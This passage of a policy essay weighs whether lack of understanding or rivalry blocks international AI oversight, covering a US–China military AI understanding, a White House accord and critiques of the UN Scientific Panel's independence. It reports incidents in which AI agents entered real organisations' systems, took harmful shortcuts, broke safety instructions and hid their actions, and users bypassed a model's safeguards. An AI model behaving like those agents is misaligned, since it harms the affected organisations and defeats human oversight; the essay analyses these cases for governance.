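The most specific result was an understanding about military AI, which Bessent described in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). He also said both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who approved an attack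 and then let an AI system choose every target would satisfy the second version but not the first. No written statement after the talks included the understanding, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, so outsiders cannot check which version the leaders accepted. China's state news agency reported only a general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes.

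The UN Panel can't study military AI, so the two leaders reached this understanding without an international assessment of the subject. This is some evidence that governments can act without a shared scientific account. But they may find it hard to turn a vague understanding into rules without one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that there was still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war.

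The United States and China remained rivals throughout. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the main unresolved disputes. The incident channel and the military understanding didn't require either country to give up any advantage in these areas.

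The incident channel between Washington and Beijing also depends on what each government knows. In Anthropic's earliest case of a model entering a real organisation's systems, the company didn't notice for roughly three months, so no such channel could have carried a warning before then.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Other governments will learn little from it unless the auditors publish what they find.

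The accord makes it harder to explain the American position on the UN as disbelief in the risks. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good" but has also said it has "some bad elements" that people need to watch. He accepted outside auditors under an American arrangement while rejecting "any form of globalist regulation". He seems to object less to scrutiny than to who would be in charge of it.

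### Which explanation fits the events better

A government can hardly regulate a danger it can't describe, and leaders are unlikely to impose costs on their own companies unless experts can demonstrate the risk. People who think a lack of understanding is the main obstacle can point to the summer of 2026, when the evidence became much more concrete. The United States and China agreed on the incident channel about ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, and the White House accord followed within days.

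They can also point to the American order in June that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in response to a technical claim. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the order followed a report that users could bypass the safeguards of the Fable 5 model to help find software flaws. Anthropic disputed this but added new safeguards, which helped persuade the government to lift the controls on 30 June, within 18 days of imposing them.

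The American government probably knows more about frontier AI than any other. It tests unreleased models and receives confidential data from developers, yet it is also the most prominent opponent of international oversight. Many of the governments that know least have been the strongest supporters of the UN's work. This suggests that ignorance isn't the main obstacle to international oversight. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and better evidence about the risks wouldn't remove that motive.

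This comparison isn't conclusive either. American officials know a lot about American models but much less about what China has in secret, and fear of a rival's hidden progress comes partly from a lack of knowledge. A country with no frontier developers for future rules to restrict also risks little by supporting the Panel.

| Event | Main subject of disagreement | Explanation it fits better |
|---|---|---|
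| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Little, since it bound nobody | Neither clearly |
| Paris summit, 2025 | Interests, and what the text left out | Rivalry and commercial interests |
| Vote on the UN Panel, February 2026 | Authority | Sovereignty |
| US order on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Facts, namely how easily users could bypass a safeguard | Understanding, though one government decided alone |
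| Geneva Dialogue, July 2026 | Authority, for the United States | Neither clearly |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Little about the need for warnings | Understanding |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Authority, national or international | Both |
| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Interests, especially access to chips | Mostly rivalry |

Most of the events that fit the case for better understanding required little of governments or lasted a short time. A warning channel, for example, doesn't slow anyone's research. The hardest test would be whether an assessment could persuade a government to accept a lasting and burdensome limit on its own developers, and none of these events comes close to that.

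### Has the UN Panel shown its independence?

An assessment can influence only the people who trust it. A week after the *Preliminary Report* appeared, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that its authors hadn't shown that they were independent of industry or governments. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, note that the report names its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. It doesn't give the amounts or any conditions, and it contains no declarations of members' interests. Candidates had to make disclosures, but readers can't see them.

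Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence that funders control the Panel. They object that the public has to take its independence on trust. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel, so the criticism isn't opposition to having one.

Ahmed (2026) reported in September that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The article was headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*. According to a Guardian disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, the Omidyar Network said in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic.

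A donor's shares in Anthropic don't prove that the donor influenced the report, and such influence would be hard to recognise. The Panel's warning that safety depends on developers' goodwill is unflattering to Anthropic, but a claim that its models are dangerously powerful might help to sell them. flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* complains that the Panel based its claims about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos on two pages by Anthropic and one by Mozilla, a partner in Anthropic's programme. Readers would need to know whether anyone independent had confirmed those claims.

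Tucker and colleagues make the same criticism more generally. They say the Panel warns that developers test their own products, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. The criticism is fair, but the Panel could hardly have excluded all such evidence, because without it the Panel would have had little to say about the newest models. It could have stated, for each important claim, who produced the evidence and what access outsiders had.

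Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies, according to Oweke. One is Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, who said in September that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes both her and Bengio, who wanted people to distinguish what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page shows that Bengio is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer ways to build AI. A suspicious reader could think these jobs give Barral a reason to want less alarm and Bengio a reason to want more. Both may be saying what they believe, but published declarations of interests would at least tell readers what to keep in mind.

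Tucker and colleagues also found it unclear whether governments could filter the Panel's work. The UN says the findings need no government approval, which partly answers this concern. But the Panel's secretariat is part of the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy mandate. Oweke writes that governments had been unwilling to give that office the job.

The Umeå group proposes that the Panel publish how it reaches conclusions, records of its deliberations, and its members' competing views. The group also wants a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding, and a clear separation between the scientists and the secretariat. The European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them.

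Some of these proposals would slow the Panel down. The IPCC's assessment cycles take six to seven years, partly because of such extensive procedures, and its findings about the climate don't go out of date within months. But publishing declarations and donation amounts would take very little of the scientists' time. An earlier proposal, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), might make the Panel both faster and more open. It suggested that working groups report every six months and publish their reports as preliminary drafts, so that outsiders could challenge a finding before it reached the annual report.

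### Blaming the model or the company

In September the Panel published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face incident. Three of the Umeå researchers, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief's explanation of the attack treats a company's failure as a technical mystery. In their view, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They would prefer to make companies legally liable for the damage. They also criticise phrases suggesting that agents "willingly" took risks, because a model's written reasoning may be plausible text rather than a record of its motives.

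The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) calls OpenAI's neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson". The Panel is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Both accounts could be true, since a careless company can also have a badly trained model.

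Governments need to know whether a careful company would have had the same problem. If care would have prevented it, courts and insurers might deal with most of it. Otherwise, liability would penalize companies for the damage without showing them how to prevent it, although it would give them a strong reason to find out. The Panel also notes that courts would struggle to decide what counts as reasonable care with such new technology. The similar incidents at other companies don't establish whether care would have been enough. Google's Gemini broke into real companies because it misidentified them as part of its test, which suggests poor isolation more than a goal of its own.

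### Why most countries have to take findings on trust

To check a claim about a frontier model, a government needs access to the model, skilled testers, and enough computing power and time to repeat the work. Most countries lack the expertise, and even those that have it can lose access, as they did when Anthropic disabled two models worldwide in June. Officials in countries without their own testers have to trust the company that supplied the evidence and the scientists who interpreted it.

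Doubts about independence are therefore expensive. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and an assessor who is right 90% of the time reports that it is. If the ministry fully trusts the assessor, its estimate rises to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79.

Now suppose it suspects, with a probability of 30%, that the assessor would have reported danger whatever the evidence. It would then expect such a report 93% of the time if the model is dangerous and 37% of the time if it is safe, so its estimate rises only to

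(0.3 × 0.93) / (0.3 × 0.93 + 0.7 × 0.37) ≈ 0.52.

Even if the assessor is completely honest, the suspicion means that a warning that would have been fairly convincing now puts the chance of danger at little better than even. If a ministry ran its own equally accurate and independent test and also found danger, its estimate would rise to 91%. A ministry that can't test must rely on the assessor's reputation alone.

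A correct finding can also seem irrelevant. Tucker and colleagues think the *Preliminary Report* gives too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and too little to harms from systems already in use. They suspect this reflects the research interests of prominent members. Developers train and optimise current models for only a few of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, which may matter more to many governments than a dangerous ability in an unreleased model.

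The Panel warns that control over AI lies with "a handful of firms in a handful of countries", but it also wants poorer countries to adopt AI quickly. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, points out that this may require investment and infrastructure from those same firms. He argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is partly a political choice, even when the science is careful. The capacity-building that China has requested could help, because a country that trained its own testers could check some findings itself, whatever it thought of the Panel's priorities.

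### Evaluators inside companies and checks on a slowdown

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation in "We Must Pace the Frontier". Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators would mainly reduce secrecy, because they could examine unreleased internal models, which published documents rarely cover. They could also save time by testing a system during development instead of rushing in the days before release. How much other governments gain would depend on what the evaluators are allowed to report and to whom. If each company lets them speak only to its own board, the UN Panel will be no better informed. Companies also shouldn't be able to dismiss evaluators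 for unwelcome findings.

Their presence wouldn't by itself create shared measures. An evaluator at Anthropic and another at OpenAI could use different harnesses and count cheating differently, and a government still couldn't compare their results. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described could help the United States and China develop shared measures, if it takes place.

Tools for verifying a slowdown would reduce another kind of secrecy, about what rivals are doing. Inspectors might, for example, monitor how much computing power large data centres use for training. If a slowdown followed, assessments would also stay useful for longer. If time horizons doubled every eight months instead of every four, a report based on 14-month-old evidence would understate them by a factor of about 3.4 instead of 11.

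Verification can't start without an agreed measure. Like existing rules of that kind, a limit on computing power for training wouldn't count the computing power a model uses while it answers. Any verification tool would also face the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, in which monitoring good enough to deter cheating may reveal too much for either side to accept.

The governments that matter most have shown little sign of wanting a slowdown that would need verifying. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has implied that the industry doesn't need to slow down, although his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of vastly superhuman systems. Verification tools would probably take years to develop and test, so a government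 that might want a slowdown later has a reason to pay for the research now.
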